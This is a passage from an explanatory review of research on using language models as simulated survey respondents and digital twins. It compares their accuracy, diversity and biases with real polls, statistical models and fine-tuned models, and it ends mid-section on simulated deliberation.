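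The distance was 0.48 even when the researchers copied the profiles of people who had answered each question, so a poor choice of personas does not explain the difference. Gaps in the model's knowledge of public opinion do not fully explain it either. On the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were worst, their average distance from the real results was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

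GPT-4o therefore had information about the spread of opinion that was missing from its simulated respondents' answers. A description of public opinion can't replace those respondents for every purpose, because it estimates how many Americans hold each view but not which views the same person holds. Methods that ask for distributions directly have the same limit.

Newer models also have trouble with random draws, though to different degrees. Jang and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on five distributions each. The distance was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 tests. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, with an average distance of about 0.29, yet it also gave simulated Singaporeans identical answers on eight questions. Better random draws may not be enough if a model rates only one answer as plausible for the people it is simulating.

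### Portraying a group from the outside

A model may also give members of a group similar answers because it has learned a stereotype of them. According to Wang and colleagues, this can happen because online texts rarely state the author's demographic attributes. When a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider. A model asked to answer as a blind person may then imitate what sighted people write about blindness.

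They tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions in their own words, and 100 people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, also gave 100 answers each. The researchers removed explicit mentions of the identity and compared each model's answers with those of both groups on six measures, which gave 24 comparisons for each question.

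The table shows the number of comparisons in which the simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. The column for political questions is out of 48 because there were two for each identity.

| Simulated identity | What life is like as a member of the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
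| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the simulated answers were also closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 for women. These counts overstate the independent evidence, because several measures compare the same texts in different ways. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision who could not fully see the images of crowds at the border.

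If this explanation is right, prompting a model with a name instead of a label such as "Black man" should bring its answers closer to what members of the group say, because texts more often appear with their writer's name than with such a label. Wang and colleagues found that typically Black names often had this effect, with exceptions such as Black men simulated by Llama 2. Typically White names helped less.

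The simulated answers were also less varied than the human ones for all four models, on every question and nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five broad categories, fewer than the human answers covered. That result is somewhat uncertain because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models' answers, but measures based on wording showed the same pattern. For example, when describing life as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. The human answers were more diverse, and one came from someone who uses both "he" and "they".

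Stereotypes probably account for only part of the missing variety. On questions about whether a message was offensive, the models' answers were no closer to outsiders' answers than to members', but they still varied too little. The prompts also gave the model only one identity and told it to speak from that perspective, which may encourage it to mention the identity in every answer. A longer profile might make any single stereotype less prominent.

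Stereotyping helps explain why simulated groups can be too far apart as well as too uniform. The Democrats simulated by ChatGPT liked liberals more than real Democrats do, which fits a common image of the party's supporters. If a model gives most members of a group the views of the group's most recognisable members, the group's average opinion shifts and its members disagree less.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore real differences

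An obvious way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, the setting that makes a model's less likely answers more common. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 99% for group A, when only 60% of its members really say yes. A temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, reduces the 99% to 91%. Reaching 60% would take a temperature of about 11:

*T* = ln(0.99 / 0.01) / ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 11

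On another question, the model might also give "yes" a probability of 99%, while 90% of people say yes. The right temperature would then be about 2.1. No single temperature works for both questions, and without human answers a researcher can't tell which temperature either question needs.

GPT-4o's output probabilities can be far more lopsided than this. When Jang and colleagues asked it to choose randomly, with a 70% chance of A, it favoured A by more than a million to one. Producing the 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17. On 13 of the Pew questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the average distance from the real results from 0.48 to 0.46.

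In longer answers, high temperatures also produce nonsense, because the setting applies to every word. Wang and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. The answers became incoherent at 1.4, the only temperature at which they matched the variety of human answers on one measure, the share of unusual words and phrases. Even there, they varied less than human answers on the three measures that reflect meaning.

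Even a temperature that produced the right proportions would add the wrong kind of variation. Real people differ from one another in fairly lasting ways, so someone who opposes a policy today will probably still oppose it next week. A model at a high temperature in effect picks each answer at random, independently of its earlier answers. If 60% of its answers for members of group A are "yes", two answers from the same simulated person will match only 52% of the time, which is no more often than answers from two different members of the group. The Americans whom Park and colleagues surveyed gave the same answer 79.5% of the time after two weeks.

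The simulated group would then have the right variance, but all of it would be noise within each simulated person. In the European simulations, such noise already made up about 95% of the variance between simulated people in the same country. A persona prompt contains no information about which of two people with the same profile supports a policy, and raising the temperature doesn't add any.

Jang and colleagues got better results by varying the order of the answer options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the average distance on the 100 Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. It also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, raising the correlation from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variation was not pure noise. But a simulated person's opinion still depended partly on the order of the options,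 which is not why real people hold different opinions.

### From single answers to whole respondents

The Singapore simulations also produced unrealistic combinations of answers. Lam and colleagues measured how closely the answers to each pair of questions were related, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other). When GPT-5.4 answered all the questions in one prompt, the value for casual sex and sex before marriage was 0.88 among simulated Singaporeans, compared with 0.40 among real ones. The simulated Singaporeans' answers about immigration were, on average, too loosely related.

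Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap compares all of a person's answers at once. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, where each question counts from 0 (the same answer) to 1 (opposite ends of the scale, or different answers when the options have no order). The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one, and take the 95th percentile, which is the distance that only 5% of people exceed.
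2. Do the same for the distance from each human respondent to the nearest other human.
3. Divide the first result by the second.

A coverage gap of 1 means the simulated sample matches people as closely as another human sample would. A gap of 1.27 means the people the simulation represents worst are about 27% further from their nearest match than they would be with a human sample. Using the 95th percentile instead of the average gives more weight to people with unusual combinations of views, whom a simulation that varies too little is most likely to miss.

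Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the reverse distance, from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, and divided it by the same human figure. When this ratio is below 1 but the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated respondents cluster around typical people, and other people have no close match.

The World Values Survey analysis used 100 questions and 2,594 American respondents, who were sorted into 730 overlapping groups of people sharing up to eight attributes. Each model simulated 100 respondents per group. As a check, replacing the simulated respondents with a separate sample of real people gave a coverage gap of 1.001.

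| Source of the simulated respondents | Coverage gap | Reverse distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Independent draws from the human totals | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Statistical model with related answers | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The last two rows show the generators mentioned earlier. One draws each answer independently, and the other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions. Both did better than all six language models.

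Kumagae and Kaneko checked how much the generators gained from being fitted to the same people they were trying to match. In groups with at least 200 people, they fitted both generators to 100 respondents and tested them on 100 others. The coverage gap was 1.17 for independent draws and 1.09 for the copula, still lower than for any language model (1.19 to 1.26). Both generators still had real answers from similar people, which the language models did not, so the comparison doesn't show that the generators would do better where no survey exists.

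Gemma, Gemini and Llama had reverse distances well below 1, so their simulated respondents were too close to typical people. The other three models had reverse distances near 1, but many real people still had no close match among their simulated respondents. Too little spread is therefore only part of the problem, since a sample can be spread out and still contain the wrong combinations of answers.

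To find out how much of the gap came from wrong percentages on single questions, the researchers changed some of the simulated answers until the distribution for every question matched the human one. The coverage gaps fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. This removed about a third to a half of each model's excess over 1, and the rest must come from how answers to different questions combine.

A common check on the relations between questions would not have detected this problem. It calculates each group's average answers and tests whether the questions are correlated across groups as they are in the human data. Independent draws score 0.994 on this test, while human samples compared with each other score 0.995. The score uses only group averages, so shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each group doesn't change it.

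Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's coverage gap by at most 0.033. Qwen's simulated respondents became more spread out (the reverse distance rose from 0.81 to 1.09) but moved hardly any closer to the people they had missed (the coverage gap fell only from 1.29 to 1.26).

On a smaller selection of groups, the full GPT-5.4 had a coverage gap of 1.20, compared with 1.27 for its nano version. But its reverse distance was much lower, at 0.69 compared with 0.99, so its simulated respondents were more tightly clustered around typical people. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a reverse distance of 0.69, and a slightly larger coverage gap than the cheaper Flash-Lite version.

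Simulating more people reduces the coverage gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, the three models tested at that size still had coverage gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, these models would need at least 500,000 simulated respondents to represent 100 Americans as well as another 100 Americans would.

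## Adding personal detail and training on survey data

Simulating thousands more people adds little if every prompt contains the same few attributes. Researchers have also tried giving the model much more information about each person, training it on real survey answers, and asking it to describe a group's answers instead of answering as one member. Personal detail can greatly improve predictions about individuals, but mainly on questions similar to ones those people have already answered.

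### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues, whose demographic simulations barely beat the base rate, also built richer simulations of the same people. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, asking fixed questions about their life and views and following up on their answers. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a 44-question personality test and played economic games for real money. The researchers then gave each person's interview, survey answers or both to Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, leaving out the answers it had to predict.

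| Information in the prompt | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
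| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The third column shows the usual way of reporting such results, which is to divide accuracy by people's test-retest consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists several published figures of this kind, including 0.83 to 0.86 for an earlier version of these simulations and 0.88 for simulations based on the *Twin-2K-500* dataset. These figures sound impressive, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 0.75 in the table. The last column instead measures how far each method gets from that rule towards people's own consistency:

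share = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

On this measure, an interview achieves half of the possible improvement, about nine times as much as the demographic and political attributes.

Some of this gain comes from facts rather than opinions. The interviews explicitly answered about one survey question in ten, and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews were more useful than survey answers for predicting people's background, work, religion and well-being, but less useful for predicting attitudes.

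Much shorter interviews worked nearly as well. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. A bullet-point summary of the interview gave 68.7% accuracy, so the model was mostly using what people said rather than how they said it.

Personal detail did not improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic and political attributes and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. In one game, players decided how much money to send to a partner, who could return some of it. Real participants sent 68% on average, while the simulated participants sent 52%. What people say about themselves may be of little use in predicting what they do when money is at stake.

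The richer simulations restored some of the missing spread. The standard deviation of simulated answers rose from 70% of the human figure to 87%, so the variance rose from about half of the human figure to three-quarters. But simulated people's answers to different questions were still too strongly correlated. The average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.36 when the simulations used demographic and political attributes and 0.21 when they used the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.12 among real participants.

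The loss of spread also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, even the demographic simulations kept 94% of the human standard deviation, although they were less accurate (56.2%). Some of that spread was probably random, since GPT-4o repeated its answer only 79% of the time across two runs of the interview-based simulations, compared with 96% for Opus 5.5.

The 72.8% figure may overstate accuracy for the wider population, because it covers only people who returned for the second survey. Among 415 people who completed the interview but did not return, accuracy was 68.3%.

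Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in the method. Three co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, a fourth owns shares in it, and a fifth co-founded another company that simulates populations. The researchers collected the data before these companies were founded but revised the work afterwards.

### What a statistical model gets from the same answers

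Park and colleagues also trained a statistical model, made up of many small decision trees, to predict each answer from the person's other survey answers, personality test and demographic attributes. It was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the language model given survey answers. The language model matched the statistical model's accuracy only when it was also given the interview.

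This comparison gives the statistical model an advantage, because it was trained on about 840 other participants' answers to the same question. The table shows how accurate the model was when trained on fewer answers.

| Other people's answers to the question | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 841 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the statistical model | 57.6% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 72.6% |

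With 200 people's answers, the statistical model was about as accurate as the language model was with none, so the language model's general knowledge substituted for roughly 200 answers to each question. The statistical model will probably predict other people's answers better if 400 people have already answered the question and the rest of the survey, but a researcher can't fit one if nobody has answered the question yet.

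Language models also make better use of interviews than decision trees do. When the researchers converted the transcripts into numbers for the decision trees, accuracy was 61.6%, no better than with five demographic and political attributes. The language model, given the same transcripts as text, reached 69.4%.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's record. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well twins predict answers on new topics. Participants from *Twin-2K-500* took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each twin's prompt contained its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other topics.

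| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic and political attributes | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%, so even random answers score 63%. Twins given the full record were not significantly more accurate than twins given only the 14 attributes. The full record improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 explains only about 4% of the variance between people.

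The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes 1,000 or more twins about as informative about the human average as 10 real people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

These results are much worse than those from the interviews, partly because the studies measured different things. Park and colleagues calculated some of their correlations across each person's five personality traits. The interview simulations scored 0.83 on this measure, but even the demographic ones scored 0.73, because many people have similar profiles. When the researchers compared different people on the same trait, the correlation for the interview simulations fell to 0.56. That is still far above 0.20, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

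A more important reason may be how closely the earlier answers relate to the new question. Someone's view of abortion after rape helps predict their view of abortion in cases of poverty, but their answers to a personality test may do little to predict their view of hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 100 participants. GPT-4o's accuracy was 64% when it saw all of a person's survey answers except the one it was predicting, and 60% when they also removed the rest of that question's block. With only demographic and political attributes, its accuracy in the full sample was 56%, so about half of the 8-point advantage of using survey answers came from closely related questions.

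Newer models are more accurate, but they don't necessarily make better use of personal detail. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by about 4 percentage points on the General Social Survey, and its lead was almost the same whether the models were given demographic and political attributes or interviews and survey answers. In a smaller test with 50 participants, GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, matched Opus 5.5 at 70% accuracy, while the participants' own consistency was 80%.

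### Pew's twins of its survey panel

The Pew Research Center built digital twins of members of its American Trends Panel, a group of randomly selected adults who regularly answer its surveys. It used Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to repeat three 2026 surveys, with 6,700 twins for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April.

Each twin's profile contained:

- demographic attributes such as age, race, education, income, religious attendance, county and whether the person has children
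- party, ideology, and whether and how the person voted in 2022 and 2024
- 71 further items from a 2025 survey, including general outlook, such as whether most people can be trusted, and views on specific issues, such as transgender athletes and Social Security
- observations about the person that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist.

The twins answered one question at a time, in the same order as their human counterparts, and each prompt included the twin's earlier answers. Pew then weighted the results as it would for a normal poll.

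The twins' percentages still differed from the real ones by 12 points on average, according to Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. The average error was 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black adults. For comparison, if a yes-or-no question divides people evenly, the average error of a random sample of *n* people is about:

error ≈ 40 / √*n* percentage points

We would expect an error of 12 points from a survey of roughly 11 people, while a survey of 100 would typically be off by only 4 points.

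On some questions, the twins were almost unanimous when the public was divided.

| Answer | Real adults | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| China has been getting stronger | 62% | 100% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Canada has been getting weaker | 23% | 77% |

The profiles were much more detailed than an ordinary persona prompt, but they may have contained little information about views on trade with China. As with simpler profiles, the model's best guess could then be the same for nearly everyone. The Pew Research Center found that 47% of questions had at least one answer option that no twin chose, which never happened with the real respondents. Even when asked about sleep, no twin reported four hours or less, or ten hours or more, while 7% of real adults did.

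Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Asking each twin for one answer could cause this. In the 60/40 example, giving everyone their group's majority answer turns a small gap into complete disagreement.

Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.1 on the January survey. The two models had similar average errors, at 11.4 and 13.3 points, but produced very different estimates of public opinion.

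| January 2026 | Real people | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Republicans who say their party in Congress is obliged to support his policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |

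A researcher who used only Opus would have concluded that most Republicans wanted Congress to be independent of the president, while one who used only GPT-5.1 would have concluded the opposite. Opus tended to choose moderate answers such as "somewhat", and GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of the scale. Neither model was consistently better on a particular topic, so a researcher could not have known in advance which one to trust.

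### Opinions and votes that change

A digital twin can also be out of date. Between January and April 2026, the share of Americans who approved of President Trump's performance fell from 37% to 34%, but it stayed at 46% among the twins, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). The twins of Democrats were close to the real figures. Most of the error came from the twins of Republicans, whose approval stayed at 88%, while approval among real Republicans had fallen to 69% by April.

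A person's vote in 2024 and opinions in 2025 can't show that they changed their mind in 2026. Without newer information about such changes, the model will tend to predict that Trump's voters still approve of him, much as demographic election forecasts predict that groups will keep voting the same way.

Elections that take place after the simulation are a good test, because the model can't have seen the results in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested GPT-6 Sol on 14 competitive races. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations are worse. For each state, it drew 1,000 simulated voters from a statistical model of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and current national levels of party identification. It then used GPT-6 Sol's probabilities for how each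 person would vote.

| Forecasts five weeks before the election | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The simulations did slightly worse than the polls. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error came from the simulations' larger lean towards Republicans. Such a lean affects many races at once, so 14 races in one election are weak evidence about how the methods would compare in other years. The simulations also received the 2024 results, and the comparison does not show whether the language model did better than simply adjusting those results for the national mood.

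Verasight found that demographic differences among the simulated voters were usually in the right direction but too small, the opposite of Pew's result. This may be because Verasight used probabilities. If a model gives everyone in one group a 55% chance of voting Democratic and everyone in another a 45% chance, averaging the probabilities keeps the gap at 10 points, while picking the more likely party for each person widens it to 100. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, for whom past votes and party are less informative.

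### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on real survey data. Unlike the instruction tuning described earlier, which rewards a single best answer, this training can directly reward the model for matching the share of respondents who gave each answer.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained language models on national results from global surveys. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, trained models on 3,362 questions and about 70,000 sets of answers from different groups. This reduced the gap between predicted and real distributions by up to 46% compared with other methods.

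How much such training achieves depends on what is new in the test:

- With new people, the model has already seen how others answered the same questions. It can learn each question's typical answer and how that answer relates to others, as a regression does.
- With new countries, the model knows how the question divides people elsewhere. It should at least beat the average of neighbouring countries, which did better than an untrained model in the European test described earlier.
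- With new questions, the model has to work out from the wording how people will divide. This is the hardest case and often the most useful one, because nobody has collected the answers.

The models that Cao and colleagues trained on survey data did better than untrained ones on new questions, new countries and a new survey. But even the best of them did not do well, especially on new questions.

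Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on data from four-fifths of their participants and tested it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this with a different fifth held out each time, until they had covered every participant.

| Method | Attributes only | Interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B without fine-tuning | – | 69.0% |
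| Qwen3.5-27B with fine-tuning | 62.2% | 75.2% |

Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 6 percentage points when the model received interviews and survey answers, to the highest of any method in the study. The same training helped little when the model received only age, sex, race, party and ideology. Its accuracy was then 62.2%, almost the same as the 62.1% decision trees achieved with those attributes, which suggests that both methods had found most of the information the attributes contain.

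The standard deviation of the simulated answers was also closer to the human figure with interviews and survey answers (90% of it) than with the five attributes (71%). The more accurate model was given other people's answers to every test question, so these results don't show how it would do on new questions. In the economic games, it gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

A trained model can seem to have learned about demographic groups when it has actually learned about particular people. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained models to predict how individuals would rate texts on subjective qualities. Including demographic attributes improved the predictions, but mostly because the models had learned how specific raters behave. A detailed profile can identify a single person. If the data include only one 58-year-old Asian woman with a doctorate, a model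 can connect that profile with her ratings without learning anything about other people like her. Testing whether a model has learned about groups therefore requires people who were not in the training data.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a specialised model with much larger general ones, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which received a few examples in the prompt. The specialised model predicts how demographic groups answer questions, without using interviews or individual records, and is small enough to run on a laptop. Distance is again the share of answers that would have to change.

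| Test | Specialised model | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of group differences correct | 84.3% | 82.9% | 80.9% |
| Distance on surveys similar to the training data | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Distance on new questions | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

The small model did about as well as the two large general models on surveys similar to its training data, so it may be useful where cost or privacy matters. It did worse than both on new questions, apparently because the large models' broader knowledge helped more there than training on other surveys.

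On new questions from surveys used in training, predicting the national result for every group gave a distance of 0.056. A statistical model with demographic attributes reduced this to 0.051, and the specialised language model reduced it to 0.045. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing how the whole country answers. The language model used the demographic detail better than the statistical model did, but it still removed only about a fifth of the remaining error.

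### Asking for a distribution instead of a person

If a language model can accurately estimate what percentage of a group favours a policy, a researcher can ask for that percentage instead of simulating the group's members. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that language models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them. Jang and colleagues later found the same with GPT-4o, whose direct estimates of American opinion had less than half the error of its simulated respondents.

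The newest models can be fairly accurate at this. By the sampling-error formula above, a distance of 0.061 corresponds to asking about 43 members of the group an evenly divided yes-or-no question, and the 0.033 that Opus 5.5 achieved on new questions corresponds to asking about 147. These equivalents are rough because many questions have more than two answers and the real figures also contain sampling error. Both results are still much better than the average error of Pew's twins, which corresponds to asking roughly 11 people, although the surveys covered different questions and countries.

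Park and colleagues applied the same approach to individual answers, asking Opus 5.5 how likely each of 200 participants was to choose each possible answer. The probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 30% probability were chosen about 30% of the time. When the model had a participant's demographic and political attributes, the squared error of its probabilities was only 3% smaller than the error from using the sample's overall percentages for everyone. The error was 21% smaller with an interview, and 28% smaller with an interview and survey answers.

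This solves much of the problem of false unanimity, because a model can give each person a 60% chance of favouring a policy instead of answering "yes" for everyone with the same profile. But it doesn't add any information about which of those people favour the policy. The demographic probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, but they predicted individual answers hardly better than the overall percentages did.

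A list of percentages also can't show how opinions combine in the same person. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of a group favours higher taxes and 60% favours more spending. The share that favours both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A researcher could ask the model for the share with each combination of answers, but 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations.

Drawing each simulated person's answers from separate percentages for each question doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't account for how answers to different questions are related, and neither does Kumagae and Kaneko's crude generator. That information has to come from a source such as an existing survey in which the same people answered both questions.

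A model's separate estimates for different groups may be inconsistent with its estimate for the whole population. If a population is half men and half women, and the model estimates 40% support among men and 60% among women, overall support must be 50%. The model might still answer 56% when another prompt asks about the whole population. The Pew Research Center chose digital twins partly to avoid such contradictions, though it acknowledged that direct estimates are generally more accurate. Because each twin has a complete set of answers, the results for any subgroup are consistent with the total, but all of these results can still be inaccurate.

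## Using simulated people as evidence about human values

Country explains about 10% of the variance in a typical measure of values or preferences, so most disagreement is between people in the same country. A sample from one country contains most of the world's spread of opinion, with a standard deviation about 95% of the worldwide figure. But the country's average typically differs from the world average by about 0.3 standard deviations (√0.1), roughly the same error as an average of ten people drawn at random from the whole world. Interviewing more people in the same country doesn't reduce this error, but adding countries does. With 100 people in each of ten randomly chosen countries, the typical error falls to about 0.1 standard deviations, if all countries count equally.

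### One persona for each group

A cheap way to represent many groups is to have one simulated person answer for each. Suppose there are five groups of equal size. In each group, 55% of people mildly prefer option X, and 45% prefer option Y three times as strongly. A language model that gives each group's most common answer returns five votes for X. If a mild preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 3, the average strength of preference per person is:

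- for X: 0.55 × 1 = 0.55
- for Y: 0.45 × 3 = 1.35

A rule that adds up the strength of everyone's preferences would choose Y, but it chooses X when applied to the five personas. Simulating more people wouldn't help if they all gave the majority answer. The rule needs each group's average preference, which is 0.80 in favour of Y, and no typical member of the group holds that view.

How much harm the personas do depends on the aggregation rule. Under a simple majority rule, the real people would also choose X, so the personas would get the winner right and only make the result look unanimous. If the decision required a two-thirds majority, X would pass among the personas but fail among the people. If a budget were split between X and Y in proportion to votes, Y would get about 45% of the money based on the people's votes and nothing based on the personas'.

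Adding up strengths of preference is controversial because it requires comparing how much different people care. But a rule can protect minorities only if they appear in the data, and the majority personas remove them.

### Synthetic populations for testing and training models

The people who compare language models' responses for instruction tuning have been disproportionately Western and English-speaking, so some researchers use simulated people to add other values.

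In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas with demographic attributes from American census data. They added personality traits, and took core values and mannerisms from a list they had compiled. GPT-4 answered a question, then rewrote its answer to suit a persona, and the researchers assumed that the persona would prefer the rewritten version. This produced 317,200 preferences without asking any real people for theirs.

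Such a dataset can test whether a training method works for users who want different things. It can't show what Americans want, because the researchers chose which values the personas could have. They recruited 80 people to check the results, but these people were also pretending to be the personas. GPT-4 mostly agreed with them, so the model and the participants had similar ideas of how such a person would answer, but real people with those profiles might answer differently.

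*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) started with real survey answers instead. It used 2,000 people in 20 countries from the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study, and kept only questions about what people ought to do or prioritise. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. For example, the answers of someone who ranked family far above work might become a dilemma about missing a relative's birthday to meet a deadline. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

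The generated comparisons kept most of the information about respondents' countries. A classifier choosing among five countries identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original survey answers and 78% of the time from the comparisons. Training small models on the comparisons from one country at a time brought each model's average answers closer to that country's scores in a separate study of managers, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of other methods. People in India, Brazil and Japan tended to judge the trained models' responses as more typical of their country.

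These tests measured only how well the trained models matched a country's average or typical values. If about 90% of the variance is within countries, a model trained to give typically Indian answers will still disagree with many Indians. But the dataset preserves differences between people in the same country, so developers could use it to train models for more than one kind of person per country.

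### Simulated votes

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested whether language models could vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain. They used data from American presidential elections and from Aarau, a Swiss city where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. The models received voters' demographic attributes, political interests and, in Aarau, the kinds of project they favoured.

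Agreement between simulated and human ballots averaged 84.5% in the American elections, which had two options. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, it was 28% for a practice ballot and 6% for the real one. A conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the language models.

Agreement about which projects won was much higher, because some errors on individual ballots cancelled out. Agreement also depended on the rule used to choose winners. One rule funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. Another, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters' parts can pay for it. Agreement averaged about 70% under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, well above agreement under the popularity rule. Proportional rules tend to fund more projects, which makes some matches easier,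 but when Majumdar and colleagues counted the same number of winners for both rules, agreement was still 22.8% higher under equal shares.

Simulated ballots were more useful for people likely to abstain than for voters in general. The researchers identified likely abstainers from survey answers that suggested weak digital skills, little political engagement or distrust of institutions. These people had in fact voted, so the researchers could check their simulated ballots. People who actually abstain may be harder to simulate. *LLM Voting* (2024) also compared simulated and human votes on a public budget, and found that no temperature setting kept the simulated votes both diverse and human-like.

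Some researchers propose that each citizen train their own simulated representative. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilian volunteers who had compared pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than the assumption that left-wing people always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing people always prefer Bolsonaro's. Beating that assumption is a low standard for a system that would act for someone without asking them.

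### Simulated deliberation

In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens studies a question, discusses it and then votes. In 2017 South Korea held one on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with six language models. Each model played 498 people based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated people read summaries of the arguments and discussed them in groups of six.

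| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57% | 29–89% |
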